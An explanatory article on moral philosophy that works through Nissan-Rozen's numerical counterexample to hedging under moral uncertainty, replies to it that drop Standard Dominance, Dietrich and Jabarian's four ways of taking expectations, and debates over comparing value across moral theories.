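# Responses to Ittay Nissan-Rozen's argument against moral hedging

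## Moral hedging and Nissan-Rozen's counterexample

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is morally right or valuable that would remain even in someone who knew all the ordinary facts. Descriptive uncertainty is about those facts, such as how a coin will land. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord introduce the subject with the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it either on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

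According to one popular view, someone like Alice should hedge by weighing both how likely each moral theory is to be true and how much is at stake on each. In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that this is a mistake. He built a small numerical case in which hedging conflicts with a standard rule of rational choice, and he blamed the conflict on the assumption that amounts of moral value can be compared across theories. The arithmetic is easy to check by hand, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting the numbers.

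### Weighing theories by what is at stake

A person's credence in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, given as a number from 0 to 1. The choiceworthiness of an option, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons that the theory provides for choosing it. Nissan-Rozen's term is "moral value", which MacAskill and colleagues also use now and then for the same concept. Their default rule for moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. For an option X and theories T1 to Tn, the quantity to maximize is

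$$EC(X) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P(T_j)\cdot CW_j(X)$$

where P(Tj) is the person's credence in theory Tj and CWj(X) is the choiceworthiness of X according to that theory. In words: take the value of the option on each theory, multiply it by the credence in that theory, and add up the results.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, considers a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the money. On an impartial theory, in which the winner has credence 0.4, giving to the charity Malaria Consortium has a choiceworthiness of 1,000 and giving to close relatives has 10. On a family-centered theory, in which the winner has credence 0.6, the charity gets 40 and the relatives 60. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and that of giving to the relatives is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The charity scores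 far higher, even though the winner thinks it more likely than not that the relatives have the better claim, because the options differ by 990 points on the impartial theory and by only 20 on the family-centered theory.

Nissan-Rozen illustrates the same idea with an example about eating meat from Sepielli's *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013). A person may lean towards the view that eating meat is fine while giving some credence to the view that it is seriously wrong. She loses little by abstaining if meat is fine, but does something terrible by eating it if the stricter view is true. So, the thought goes, she has reason to abstain even though she probably doesn't have to. Makins compares this with wearing a seatbelt: drivers buckle up even though they believe they almost certainly won't crash.

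Rules based only on which theory is most likely can't reproduce this reasoning. Under one such rule, "My Favorite Theory", a person follows the theory she has most credence in and ignores the rest, so she would eat the meat (and give the lottery money to the relatives). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli, MacAskill and Ord among those who have defended some version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness instead.

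There are two theses here. The strong thesis is that a morally motivated person ought to maximize expected choiceworthiness, as in the formula. This rule is risk-neutral, so a one-half credence that an option is worth 100 and a one-half credence that it is worth 0 count the same as certainty that it is worth 50. The weak thesis is only that the amounts of value must make some difference to the choice. Someone could accept the weak thesis and reject the strong one, for instance by being cautious and giving extra weight to theories on which an option turns out badly.

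MacAskill and colleagues are less attached to the strong thesis than their formula suggests. They assume risk neutrality for clarity, and say they would accept a risk-weighted rule for moral uncertainty if such a rule turned out to be right for factual uncertainty. Nissan-Rozen's attack on both theses therefore matters, because if only the risk-neutral formula were threatened, most hedgers could amend it and continue to defend hedging.

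### Whose attitude to risk?

The counterexample depends on the fact that a moral theory can include an attitude to risk. Nissan-Rozen illustrates this with a choice between one certain death and a 0.01 chance of 100 deaths. The expected number of deaths is one in either case. A theory is risk-neutral about deaths if it treats the two options as equally bad, risk-averse if it treats the certain death as less bad, and risk-seeking if it treats the gamble as less bad. Two theories could agree about how bad one death is and how bad 100 deaths are, but still disagree about this choice. Their disagreement would be moral, since no further fact about the deaths or the probabilities would settle it.

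Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of choice under uncertainty, does not force a moral theory to be risk-neutral. It requires a person to maximize the average of some number attached to outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that number need not be proportional to choiceworthiness. A utilitarian who thinks the goodness of an outcome is its total welfare might maximize the average of a concave function of total welfare, and so prefer safe prospects to risky ones.

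The person choosing also has an attitude to risk, but the risk is about which moral theory is true. Alice, for example, may wonder whether her obligations to strangers are strong or weak. How much she should worry about the worse possibility is a question about her, or about the rule she follows, and the theories she is divided between needn't answer it. Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) make this separation explicit in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*. On their analysis, the ordinary expected-value rule is neutral towards risk about which theory is true, while its attitude to factual risk comes from the theories themselves. A person can therefore be neutral towards the first kind of risk while giving credence to a theory that is far from neutral about risks of death.

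### Bob's case

Bob is morally motivated and risk-neutral across theories, as the strong thesis requires. He is unsure about one matter of fact and gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two possible states of the world, w1 and w2. He is also unsure which of two moral theories, T1 or T2, is true, and gives each a credence of 0.5. The two uncertainties are independent, so each of the four combinations of state and theory has a credence of 0.25.

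The possible outcomes are A, B and C. On T1, A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth 0.3. On T2, A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0.6. Bob must choose between two acts. Act l yields A in state w1 and B in state w2, so it amounts to a lottery. Act c yields C whatever the state.

The theories also differ over risk. T2 is risk-neutral, so it values a gamble at the average of its outcomes. On T1, a gamble with a chance p of A, and otherwise B, is worth p². Act l gives Bob an even chance of A, so it is worth 0.5² = 0.25 on T1. A risk-neutral theory with the same values for A and B would value it at 0.5.

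| | A | B | C | Act l (A in w1, B in w2) | Act c (C in both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on T1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Value on T2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average, with credence 0.5 in each theory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

In the two columns for the acts, c scores higher than l on both T1 (0.3 to 0.25) and T2 (0.6 to 0.5). These are the only theories in which Bob has credence. According to Moral Dominance, if every theory in which one has credence ranks x above y, one should prefer x to y. Bob should therefore prefer c to l.

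Now suppose that Bob learns the state of the world before he chooses. No factual risk remains, so T1's peculiar treatment of gambles does not apply, and Bob only hedges between the theories. In w1, act l yields A, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and act c yields C, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45, so Bob prefers l. In w2, act l yields B, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and act c still yields C, so Bob prefers l again.

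So Bob would prefer l to c in both w1 and w2, the only two states. Standard Dominance is the principle that if one would prefer x to y in every possible state of the ordinary facts, one should prefer x to y. By this principle Bob should prefer l to c, but he cannot do that and also prefer c to l.

Standard Dominance closely resembles the sure-thing principle in decision theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one ought to choose an option if one ought to choose it supposing that some event occurs, ought to choose it supposing that the event doesn't occur, and has no influence over whether it occurs. Moral Dominance draws on an equally basic idea. MacAskill and colleagues observe that there is an important reason against choosing an option that is impermissible on every theory in which one has credence when another option is permissible on all of them.

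Nissan-Rozen's paper describes T1 as "risk-seeking". By the usual definition it is risk-averse, since it values the even gamble between A and B at 0.25, below the average of 0.5. The slip doesn't affect the argument, which needs only a difference between T1's attitude to risk and Bob's. A risk-seeking T1 would produce the same problem in reverse. Suppose that a gamble with a chance p of A were worth the square root of p on T1, so that l was worth about 0.71, and that C were worth 0.65 on T1 and 0.45 on T2. Both theories would then rank l above c, but Bob's average for C would be 0.55 and he would prefer c in each state.

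The clash could not arise if Bob and every theory in play were risk-neutral, because he would get the same number whether he averaged over the states or the theories first. In the actual case the order makes a difference, so the instruction to maximize expected choiceworthiness is ambiguous. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, states a version of the rule that sums over states and theories together, multiplying each outcome's value on each theory by the credence in that combination of state and theory. This gives 0.25 × (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 0.5 for act l and 0.45 for act c, so Bob should choose l. Carr also mentions an alternative in which each theory's figure for an act already takes account of the uncertainty about the facts. On that reading l is worth 0.375 and c is still worth 0.45, so Bob should choose c. The first version has Bob override a verdict on which both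 theories agree, while the second has him reject an act that he would choose if he knew the state, whichever state it was.

Retreating to the weak thesis doesn't obviously help. Suppose a cautious Bob averages the square roots of the values across theories, which gives low values more weight, and both theories are risk-neutral. A and B keep their earlier values, and C is worth 0.4 on each theory. Both theories now rank l (0.5) above c (0.4), but Bob scores A and B at 0.5 each and C at about 0.63, so he prefers c in either state. The preferences are the reverse of those in the earlier case, but the two dominance principles still conflict. The conflict arises because the person's attitude to risk across theories differs from the theories' attitudes to risk about the facts. A person who is unsure which attitude to factual risk is morally correct can hardly match all of the candidates.

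### Three ways out

Nissan-Rozen sees three ways to avoid the problem. One can give up Standard Dominance and allow Bob to prefer c although he would prefer l in every state. One can give up moral hedging, so that Bob no longer has the preferences in w1 and w2 that create the problem. Or one can deny that intertheoretic comparisons are meaningful. These comparisons are between the size of a value difference under one theory and the size of a value difference under another.

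Dropping Moral Dominance would also restore formal consistency, and the rule that sums over states and theories together in effect drops it. But this is awkward for a hedger, because hedging is meant to strike a balance where moral views disagree, and Bob's two theories agree about l and c.

Nissan-Rozen prefers to deny that value can be compared between T1 and T2, which would dissolve the case. Bob's preference for l in each state rests on averages such as 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, and these make sense only if a unit of value on T1 is the same size as a unit of value on T2. If nothing fixes the relative size of the units, we can double all of T2's numbers without changing how T2 ranks any option or gamble. The averages become 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.75 for C, so Bob now prefers c in w1 and l in w2, and Standard Dominance no longer applies. T1 and T2 each rank c above l whatever the relative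 size of the units, but the argument for l depends on one particular choice.

Denying that comparisons across theories make sense also rules out hedging, since a person cannot weigh amounts that have no common measure. In that sense, this response includes the second way out and adds an explanation of why hedging fails. The explanation needs its own support, and Nissan-Rozen argues for it separately. Bob's case proves that a set of attractive claims is inconsistent, but not which of them is false. A philosopher who was already confident that the comparisons make sense could accept all the arithmetic and reject one of the other claims.

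The case also assumes that the values of A, B and C on each theory are fixed independently of how the theory ranks gambles. On T1, C is worth 0.3 and an even chance of A or B is worth 0.25. Bob's averages mean what they seem to mean only if the 0.3 measures an amount of moral value in its own right.

### Could hedging survive where the facts are certain?

Bob is uncertain about both morality and the facts, so a defender of hedging might reply that his case shows only that hedging fails when factual uncertainty is also present. Someone who knows all the relevant facts, as Alice does, could then still hedge. This restriction would be easy for defenders to accept, because MacAskill and colleagues generally assume certainty about the facts for simplicity, and *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* does the same.

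Nissan-Rozen rejects the retreat to hedging only under factual certainty. The retreat fails because the argument for l uses hedging only when Bob considers what he would prefer if he knew the state to be w1 and what he would prefer if he knew it to be w2. In both cases the facts are certain, so a person who hedges only under factual certainty still has both of the preferences that the example requires. Standard Dominance then extends those preferences to the situation in which Bob doesn't know the state. The argument doesn't use a rule for hedging under moral and factual uncertainty together, so giving up such a rule doesn't affect it.

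Someone who wants to keep hedging in the easy cases, and also to follow the theories when they all agree, must therefore deny that what Bob would prefer in each state determines what he should prefer before he knows the state. That means giving up Standard Dominance, as MacAskill and colleagues do in a footnote.

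## The reply that Standard Dominance should be given up

MacAskill and colleagues give this reply in footnote 8 of their book's introduction, attached to the remark that they will generally assume certainty about the facts. They call the argument interesting but do not find it compelling, because anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously, and is unsure how risk-averse morality requires her to be, "should not find what Nissan-Rozen calls 'Standard Dominance' plausible". Without that principle, they say, the argument fails. The three-sentence footnote does not elaborate, and the book's index has no entry for Nissan-Rozen.

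They summarize the argument as the claim that nobody can plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account at the same time. Nissan-Rozen also rejects hedging under factual certainty, but that part of his argument needs Standard Dominance too, so the reply applies to both parts.

### Why risk makes a difference

Bob prefers l to c by 0.05 in each state, yet he prefers c to l by 0.075 before he knows the state. This shift of 0.125 comes entirely from T1, which has half of Bob's credence and values l at 0.25 less than the average of its outcomes. The discount disappears when Bob supposes that the state is w1, or that it is w2, because he is then no longer considering a gamble. Standard Dominance therefore requires him to apply preferences formed without the discount to a situation in which the discount matters if T1 is true. Someone who gives T1 half their credence has good reason to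 be suspicious of that requirement.

This is presumably what MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord have in mind. But being unsure about risk aversion isn't enough to make Standard Dominance implausible. A risk-averse investor still prefers one fund to another if the first does better whatever the market does. T1 is consistent with this, since the value it assigns to a gamble on A and B rises whenever the chance of A rises.

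Bob differs from the investor because l is worse than c in some of the possibilities he is considering. On T1, l is better in w1 (1 to 0.3) and worse in w2 (0 to 0.3). On T2, l is worse in w1 (0 to 0.6) and better in w2 (1 to 0.6). When Bob supposes that the state is w1, he still faces a gamble over which theory is true, and his preference for l depends on how he evaluates that gamble.

Standard Dominance is therefore a stronger requirement on Bob than ordinary dominance is on the investor. It works like the sure-thing principle applied to events that leave some risk unresolved, and defenders of risk aversion often reject that principle. For example, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets a person give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, satisfies ordinary dominance but violates the sure-thing principle. With this step added, the footnote's position looks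 defensible.

### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Nissan-Rozen defends Standard Dominance with an argument that the footnote does not answer. He argues that someone who violates the principle is dynamically inconsistent, meaning she makes a choice now that she already knows she will want to reverse.

Suppose Bob holds l, and someone offers him c for a fee that lowers the value of whatever he ends up with by the same amount on both theories. He will pay up to 0.075. He then learns whether the state is w1 or w2. In either case, he now prefers l by 0.05 and will pay up to that much to get it back. If the fees are 0.07 and 0.04, he ends up with l again, but its value is 0.11 lower on both theories in either state.

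MacAskill and Ord (2018), two of the book's three authors, use a similar argument in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* against "My Favorite Option", the rival rule of choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible. Their imaginary decision-maker, Ursula, divides her credence almost equally among three theories. A majority of the theories prefers B to A, a different majority prefers C to B, and another prefers A′ to C. Ursula therefore moves from A to B to C to A′, even though all three theories value A′ one point below A. MacAskill and Ord object that the rule can leave her predictably worse off than when she started. Bob is predictably worse off too.

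Ursula learns nothing between trades, whereas Bob changes his mind because he learns the state. People often have good reason to change their minds when they learn something, but it is odd for Bob to do so when he knew in advance that learning either state would have the same effect.

If Bob foresees that he will swap back, he can protect himself by refusing the first trade and keeping l. But then he ends up with the act that both theories rank lower, which is what giving up Standard Dominance was meant to avoid. If he hadn't yet chosen, he would also pay up to 0.075 not to learn the state, because he would stick with c only if he didn't know it. Yet someone certain of either theory would find the information useful. A believer in T1 would choose l in w1 and c in w2, and a believer in T2 would do the reverse.

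Alternatively, Bob could resolve to stick with c whatever he learns. He would then avoid the fees, but at the last step he would choose the option with the lower expected choiceworthiness. That breaks the hedger's rule in a case that should be easy, because by then he knows all the relevant facts.

These problems don't refute the reply. Defenders of risk-weighted theories face the same problems with purely factual gambles, and some accept them. But giving up Standard Dominance does have drawbacks, and the footnote doesn't mention any.

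### Counting the risk as part of the outcome

A hedger might try to keep both dominance principles by describing the outcomes in more detail. If taking a gamble like l is bad according to T1, then perhaps that badness is part of the outcome when Bob takes it. "A, after running an even risk of B" would then be a different outcome from plain A.

Suppose that T1 deducts 0.25 from each outcome of l. On T1, l is then worth 0.75 in w1 and −0.25 in w2, which still averages to 0.25. With T1 and T2 weighted equally, l is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375 in w1 and 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.375 in w2. Both figures are below c's 0.45, so Bob prefers c in each state as well as overall, and the clash disappears.

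Dietrich and Jabarian provide some support for this move. They say that outcomes should include everything that could bear value according to the person, which may include intentions and the context of the choice. If running a risk is bad in itself on T1, a description of the outcome that leaves out the risk is incomplete.

However, not every risk-averse theory is like that. The deduction requires T1 to imply that something is worse about w1, where A has happened, merely because B might have happened instead. This is plausible for some risks. A driver who speeds home and hits nobody has arguably still done something bad. But the redescription would misstate a theory that disfavors a 0.01 chance of 100 deaths because 100 deaths would be so terrible, and that implies nothing bad has happened if everyone survives.

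Standard Dominance would also be empty if hedgers could add a deduction whenever they needed one, because no pattern of choices would ever violate it. They therefore need an independent account of which deductions are legitimate. The finer outcomes also fit awkwardly into Dietrich and Jabarian's formal model, which requires that each outcome be the certain result of some option. No option could yield "A, after running an even risk of B" with certainty.

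The redescription does not stop the trades either. After Bob has swapped l for c and learned the state, he can take l back without risk, so T1 deducts nothing. He gets plain A or plain B, each with an average value of 0.5, and is still willing to pay for it.

### Treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike

Does the footnote fit the positive case for hedging? MacAskill and Ord argue that we should handle moral uncertainty the same way as factual uncertainty, because we don't normally switch decision theories when the subject matter changes. Moral truths may be necessary, but so are mathematical truths, and someone who has no idea what the 1000th digit of π is should still be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is a 7.

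MacAskill and Ord also describe Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether this uncertainty is factual (what can chickens experience?) or moral (what makes something a person?). MacAskill and Ord think it would be bizarre if she had to find out which it is before deciding.

The usual form of the rule can have this result. In an example from Dietrich and Jabarian, a person has a credence of 0.5 in each of two risk-averse theories. Option 1 has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. Option 2 has an even chance of an outcome that both theories value at 4 and an outcome that both value at 0. With either option, the person has an even chance of getting 4 or 0. But both theories value the factual gamble at only 1, so the usual rule scores option 1 at 2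 and option 2 at 1. If the alternative to the gamble is an option that both theories value at 1.5, then according to the rule the person should take the gamble if the uncertainty is moral and refuse it if the uncertainty is factual. Someone in Sophie's position, who can't tell which kind of uncertainty she faces, would have to find out before she could follow the rule.

Bob's clash has the same source, because he is neutral about moral risk but takes his attitude to factual risk from the theories. The argument from equal treatment therefore counts against the version of hedging that the footnote protects.

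MacAskill and Ord's openness to Buchak's theory doesn't settle the matter. The advice to use the same risk-weighted rule for both kinds of uncertainty is clear if there is a single correct attitude to risk and one knows what it is. But the footnote is about someone who is unsure how risk-averse she morally ought to be, and she can't apply the advice until she resolves that uncertainty. One could reply that attitudes to risk belong to rationality, not morality. In that case Bob's two theories disagree partly about decision theory, and the book sets aside uncertainty about decision theory.

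### Four ways to take an expectation

The two readings of the hedger's rule that give Bob different advice are among four that Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish. They argue that earlier work took the first of these for granted:

- Standard Expectationalism is the reading on which each moral theory's figure for an option already reflects the factual risk.
- Ex-Post Expectationalism is the reading that averages over outcomes and theories together.
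- Ex-Ante Expectationalism first works out the option's overall chance of yielding each amount of value, given both uncertainties. It then takes each theory's value for that pooled gamble, and averages across the theories.
- Reverse Expectationalism supposes that the outcome is known but the true theory is not, which leaves a purely moral gamble over amounts of value. It takes each theory's value for that gamble, and averages across theories and outcomes.

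If a(x) is the chance of outcome x under option a, the four quantities are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Standard:}\quad & \sum_j P(T_j)\, CW_j(a)\\
\text{Ex-Post:}\quad & \sum_x \sum_j a(x)\, P(T_j)\, CW_j(x)\\
\text{Ex-Ante:}\quad & \sum_j P(T_j)\, CW_j(g_a)\\
\text{Reverse:}\quad & \sum_x \sum_j a(x)\, P(T_j)\, CW_j(g_x)
\end{aligned}$$

where g with subscript a is the pooled gamble over amounts of value that the option creates, and g with subscript x is the gamble that remains when only the outcome x is known. In the example with 4 and 0, Ex-Post scores both options at 2 and Ex-Ante scores both at 1, so these two theories treat Sophie's possible uncertainties alike. Reverse gives 1 for the moral gamble and 2 for the factual one, the opposite of Standard.

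Dietrich and Jabarian don't discuss Bob, but their theories are easy to apply to him. The Standard and Ex-Post scores are already worked out. Under Ex-Ante, l amounts to an even chance of 1 or 0, which again scores 0.375, and c amounts to an even chance of 0.3 or 0.6, which T2 values at 0.45.

The case gives T1's values only for gambles between A and B, so it leaves open T1's value for that last gamble. One natural extension is that T1 values any gamble at the square of the expected square root of value. This gives p² for a chance p of A, as before, and about 0.437 for the even chance of 0.3 or 0.6, so c scores about 0.444. But c wins under any extension on which T1 values an even chance of 0.3 or 0.6 above 0.3 for certain. Reverse gives the same scores, because A and B, taken alone, are each an even moral gamble between 1 and 0.

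| | Score of l | Score of c | Choice before Bob knows the state | Choice once he knows it, in either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.375 | 0.45 | c | l |
| Ex-Post | 0.5 | 0.45 | l | l |
| Ex-Ante | 0.375 | 0.444 | c | c |
| Reverse | 0.375 | 0.444 | c | c |

Bob changes his choice on learning the state only if he follows Standard. If he follows Ex-Post, he chooses l throughout, which avoids the clash but goes against both theories. MacAskill and Ord could hardly accept that, because they motivate the subject with the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally and thinks that animal welfare might matter morally. The risotto is better on one of her theories and no worse on the other, and they think that ordering the foie gras would clearly be a mistake.

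Ex-Ante and Reverse choose c throughout because they extend T1's risk aversion to the question of which theory is true, and A and B are both risky bets on that question. So the clash Bob faces depends on his neutrality towards moral risk, and a hedger who gives up that neutrality can keep both dominance principles in this case.

Reverse and Ex-Ante do worse in other cases. Reverse scores the factual gamble between 4 and 0 at 2, and so ranks it above a certain 1.5, although both moral theories rank the certain 1.5 higher. Ex-Ante can go wrong when the moral theories differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose that x is worth 0.5 on T1 in either state, and on T2 is worth 1 in w1 and 0 in w2, while y is worth 0.48 on T1 and 0.45 on T2 in either state. Both theories rank x above y. But Ex-Ante pools the values, so it applies T1's risk aversion to a risk that exists only if T2 is true. With the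 square-root rule, x scores about 0.43 and y about 0.46, so Ex-Ante ranks y above x.

In a 2018 working paper, Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defended taking one's attitude to both kinds of risk from the moral theories, arguing that this respects a person's beliefs about risk and does not impose an ad hoc attitude. In the final version they leave that defense for other work. They also set aside what this policy requires of someone who, like Bob, has credence in both a risk-averse theory and a risk-neutral one.

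### The comparison with Pareto principles

Nissan-Rozen compares Bob's conflict to the conflict between ex ante and ex post Pareto principles in welfare economics. Under the ex ante principle, society should prefer one policy to another if everyone prefers it before knowing how things will turn out. Moral Dominance is the same principle with theories in place of people. An ex post principle applies to how people fare once the uncertainty is gone, much as Standard Dominance applies to each state in turn. This second parallel is looser, because a Pareto principle applies only where there is unanimity, and Bob's theories disagree about l and c within each state. His preference for l in each state comes from his own weighing of the theories.

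A common complaint about the ex ante principle is that people may agree on a policy only because they have conflicting beliefs about the facts. That can't happen in Bob's case, since both theories assess l and c using his own credences in w1 and w2. The comparison therefore gives some support to the footnote's choice of which principle to drop.

Bob would not have to drop either if he were certain that every gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that their four theories, and the whole family of similar ones, coincide if and only if he has this certainty. They call such values "of vNM type", after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they doubt that more than a few people, if any, are so certain. T1 is not of this type as it stands. Its ranking of gambles between A and B would fit a scale on which an even chance is worth 0.5, but putting T1 on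 that scale would also change the value of C, and therefore the averages that make Bob prefer l in each state.

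## Whether value can be compared across moral theories

Bob's case depends on C being worth 0.3 on T1 in a sense independent of how T1 ranks gambles. Nissan-Rozen devotes the other half of his argument to what such numbers could mean. He considers two readings of "moral value" and thinks hedging fails on both.

### Two readings of "moral value"

On one reading, a theory's values only summarize how it ranks gambles. Suppose that X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. As MacAskill and colleagues explain the idea, the gap between X and Y equals the gap between Y and Z just when Y for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of X or Z. A theory that ranks gambles consistently has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale, on which the value of each gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. So every such theory is risk-neutral about its own values by definition.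 If a theory ranks one certain death above a 0.01 chance of 100 deaths, then 100 deaths are, on that theory's scale, more than 100 times as bad as one.

The ranking doesn't settle the scale's unit or its zero. In his doctoral thesis, *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)* (2011), Nissan-Rozen compares this to measuring temperature when he discusses whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because both measure the same thing. But if the values on T1 and T2 only summarize two separate rankings, they don't measure a shared quantity, and it is meaningless to ask whether a unit on T1 is larger than a unit on T2.

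MacAskill and colleagues call this the "arbitrary unit argument" and cite Nissan-Rozen for it. They consider it the most general argument against intertheoretic comparisons, because the others rely on particular pairs of theories that seem hard to compare.

On the second reading, moral value is a primitive quantity. C is worth 0.3 on T1 because it has that much value if T1 is true, and how T1 ranks gambles is a separate question. Comparisons of value between theories might then make sense, but theories can also differ in their attitudes to risk about value, so Bob's case arises again.

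### Bob's theories on a utility scale

This calculation is not Nissan-Rozen's, but it shows how the first reading affects his example. T1 assigns a value of p² to a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. On a utility scale that gamble must be worth p, so we replace each of T1's values with its square root. A and B stay at 1 and 0, the value of act l rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the value of C rises from 0.3 to about 0.548. T2's values are already on a utility scale.

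Since T1's unit is arbitrary, we can multiply its utilities by any number k above 0. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the averages before Bob knows the state are

$$\begin{aligned}
EC(l) &= 0.25k + 0.25\\
EC(c) &\approx 0.274k + 0.3
\end{aligned}$$

so c wins whatever k is. Once Bob knows the state, c has the same average as before, while l is worth 0.5k in w1 and 0.5 in w2. He therefore prefers l in w1 only if k is above about 1.33, and in w2 only if k is below about 0.73.

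| Size of k | Before Bob knows the state | In w1 | In w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.73 | c | c | l |
| Between 0.73 and 1.33 | c | c | c |
| Above 1.33 | c | l | c |

Bob never prefers l in both states, so the two dominance principles no longer conflict. But his choice in a known state depends on k, and nothing in T1 or T2 determines k.

The arbitrary unit argument shows that the rankings don't determine k, but it leaves open whether something else does. If something else does, a hedger could derive each theory's values from its ranking of gambles, keep both dominance principles, and still weigh the theories against each other.

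Nissan-Rozen answers that the only argument for believing value can be compared across moral theories is the appeal of hedging. That argument would be circular, since he is questioning that appeal. A good reply therefore has to support such comparisons on other grounds. To deal with Bob's case as well, it has to work for theories that differ about risk.

### Cases where the comparison seems obvious

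MacAskill and colleagues begin with examples in which value seems comparable across moral theories. Suppose that two forms of utilitarianism agree about humans, but only one gives weight to animals. It seems obvious that saving a human life is worth the same on both. If a human life counts for 1 and an animal life for 0.5, then a world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the other. People also compare moral views in ordinary speech, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong but now thinks it's outrageous.

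A sceptic could say that these comparisons are only about rank. Perhaps Laura has just moved stealing further down her list of acts, below lying, for example. MacAskill and colleagues reply that hedging seems reasonable in many cases but would be impossible if we could compare only ranks. They conclude that the best explanation of its appeal is that we can compare amounts. Nissan-Rozen considers this kind of support circular. The example of the two utilitarianisms doesn't have this problem, because one can find the comparison obvious without any view about how to act under moral uncertainty.

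Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), turns examples of this kind into an argument. He describes Clara, who is certain that she should maximize the good and that pleasure is good, but unsure whether beauty is good as well. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty matters. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, the expected value of an option is

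$$EV = \text{hedons} + (1-p)\cdot \text{aesthetons}$$

Suppose that p is 0.6, a party would produce 10 hedons, and a concert would produce 4 hedons and 20 aesthetons. The party is worth 10 and the concert is worth 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 12, so Clara should go to the concert. The theory on which both goods matter provides the exchange rate between them. The value of pleasure, which Clara does not doubt, links the two theories.

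Tarsney argues that the difficulty of comparing one pair of theories, such as utilitarianism and a strict ban on killing, is no reason to stop hedging between pairs that are easy to compare. He doesn't claim that all theories are comparable. Incomparable values can also arise without moral uncertainty, as when someone must choose between fighting for her country and caring for a sick relative, but nobody concludes from such cases that investors should stop maximizing their expected returns.

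This is independent support of the kind Nissan-Rozen asked for, but it has limits. Tarsney quotes a 1989 article by J. L. Hudson about someone with a credence of 0.6 that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realization is. Hudson argues that this person can't weigh the two goods, because she is sure that one of them is worthless. Tarsney's method doesn't work for her, because it needs some credence in a theory on which both are good, and she has none left.

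MacAskill and colleagues object that Tarsney assumes what the sceptic denies, that a hedon is worth the same on different theories unless there is some reason for a difference. They want an explanation of why comparisons hold, and Tarsney's account doesn't give one. That seems a fair demand of a full theory of comparison. But Tarsney stipulates that Clara's two theories contain exactly the same claims about pleasure and its value, and it is hard to see what could make a hedon worth more on one of them.

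Tarsney suggests that theories are comparable when they have enough content in common, and he particularly mentions common procedures for dealing with factual uncertainty. His two main examples are Clara, whose theories all maximize expected value, and David, who accepts only theories on which an absolute prohibition applies when the chance of violating it is above 0.5. In Bob's case, T1 and T2 have no such common procedure, so Tarsney's argument doesn't show that they are comparable.

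It would be hard to extend the method to them. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Annie has lived for 16 years and will live another 9 if we save her. On the utilitarian theory, saving her is worth 25 − 16 = 9. On a prioritarian theory that takes the square root of a person's years, it is worth 5 − 4 = 1, which suggests that one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. But if Annie has lived for 64 years, the prioritarian figure is about 0.54, and by the same method one prioritarian unit equals between 16 and 17 utilitarian ones.

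T1's utilities are also square roots of its original values. If we match T1 to a risk-neutral theory using a difference in value on which they agree, we get one k for small amounts and another for large amounts. Matching the original values directly would avoid this, but it treats value as primitive, which brings back Bob's problem.

Tarsney does allow for rough comparisons, where we know only that the exchange rate lies within some range. That could be enough for Bob, since he gets the same advice for any k between 0.73 and 1.33. He would still need some reason to think k lies between those values.

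Tarsney lists Nissan-Rozen among the opponents of hedging who particularly stress the comparison problem, but he doesn't discuss the counterexample. Similarly, in their chapter on comparisons, MacAskill and colleagues answer the arbitrary unit argument but don't consider theories that differ about risk.

### Value as a quantity like mass

MacAskill and colleagues draw the explanation they want from the metaphysics of quantity, where one question is whether everything in the universe could have had twice its actual mass. On a comparativist view, facts about mass are ultimately facts about how objects compare with each other, so a universe with doubled masses would be no different from ours. On an absolutist view, which they adapt from the philosopher Brent Mundy, each object has its own amount of mass and the comparisons follow from those amounts, so the doubled universe is a real possibility.

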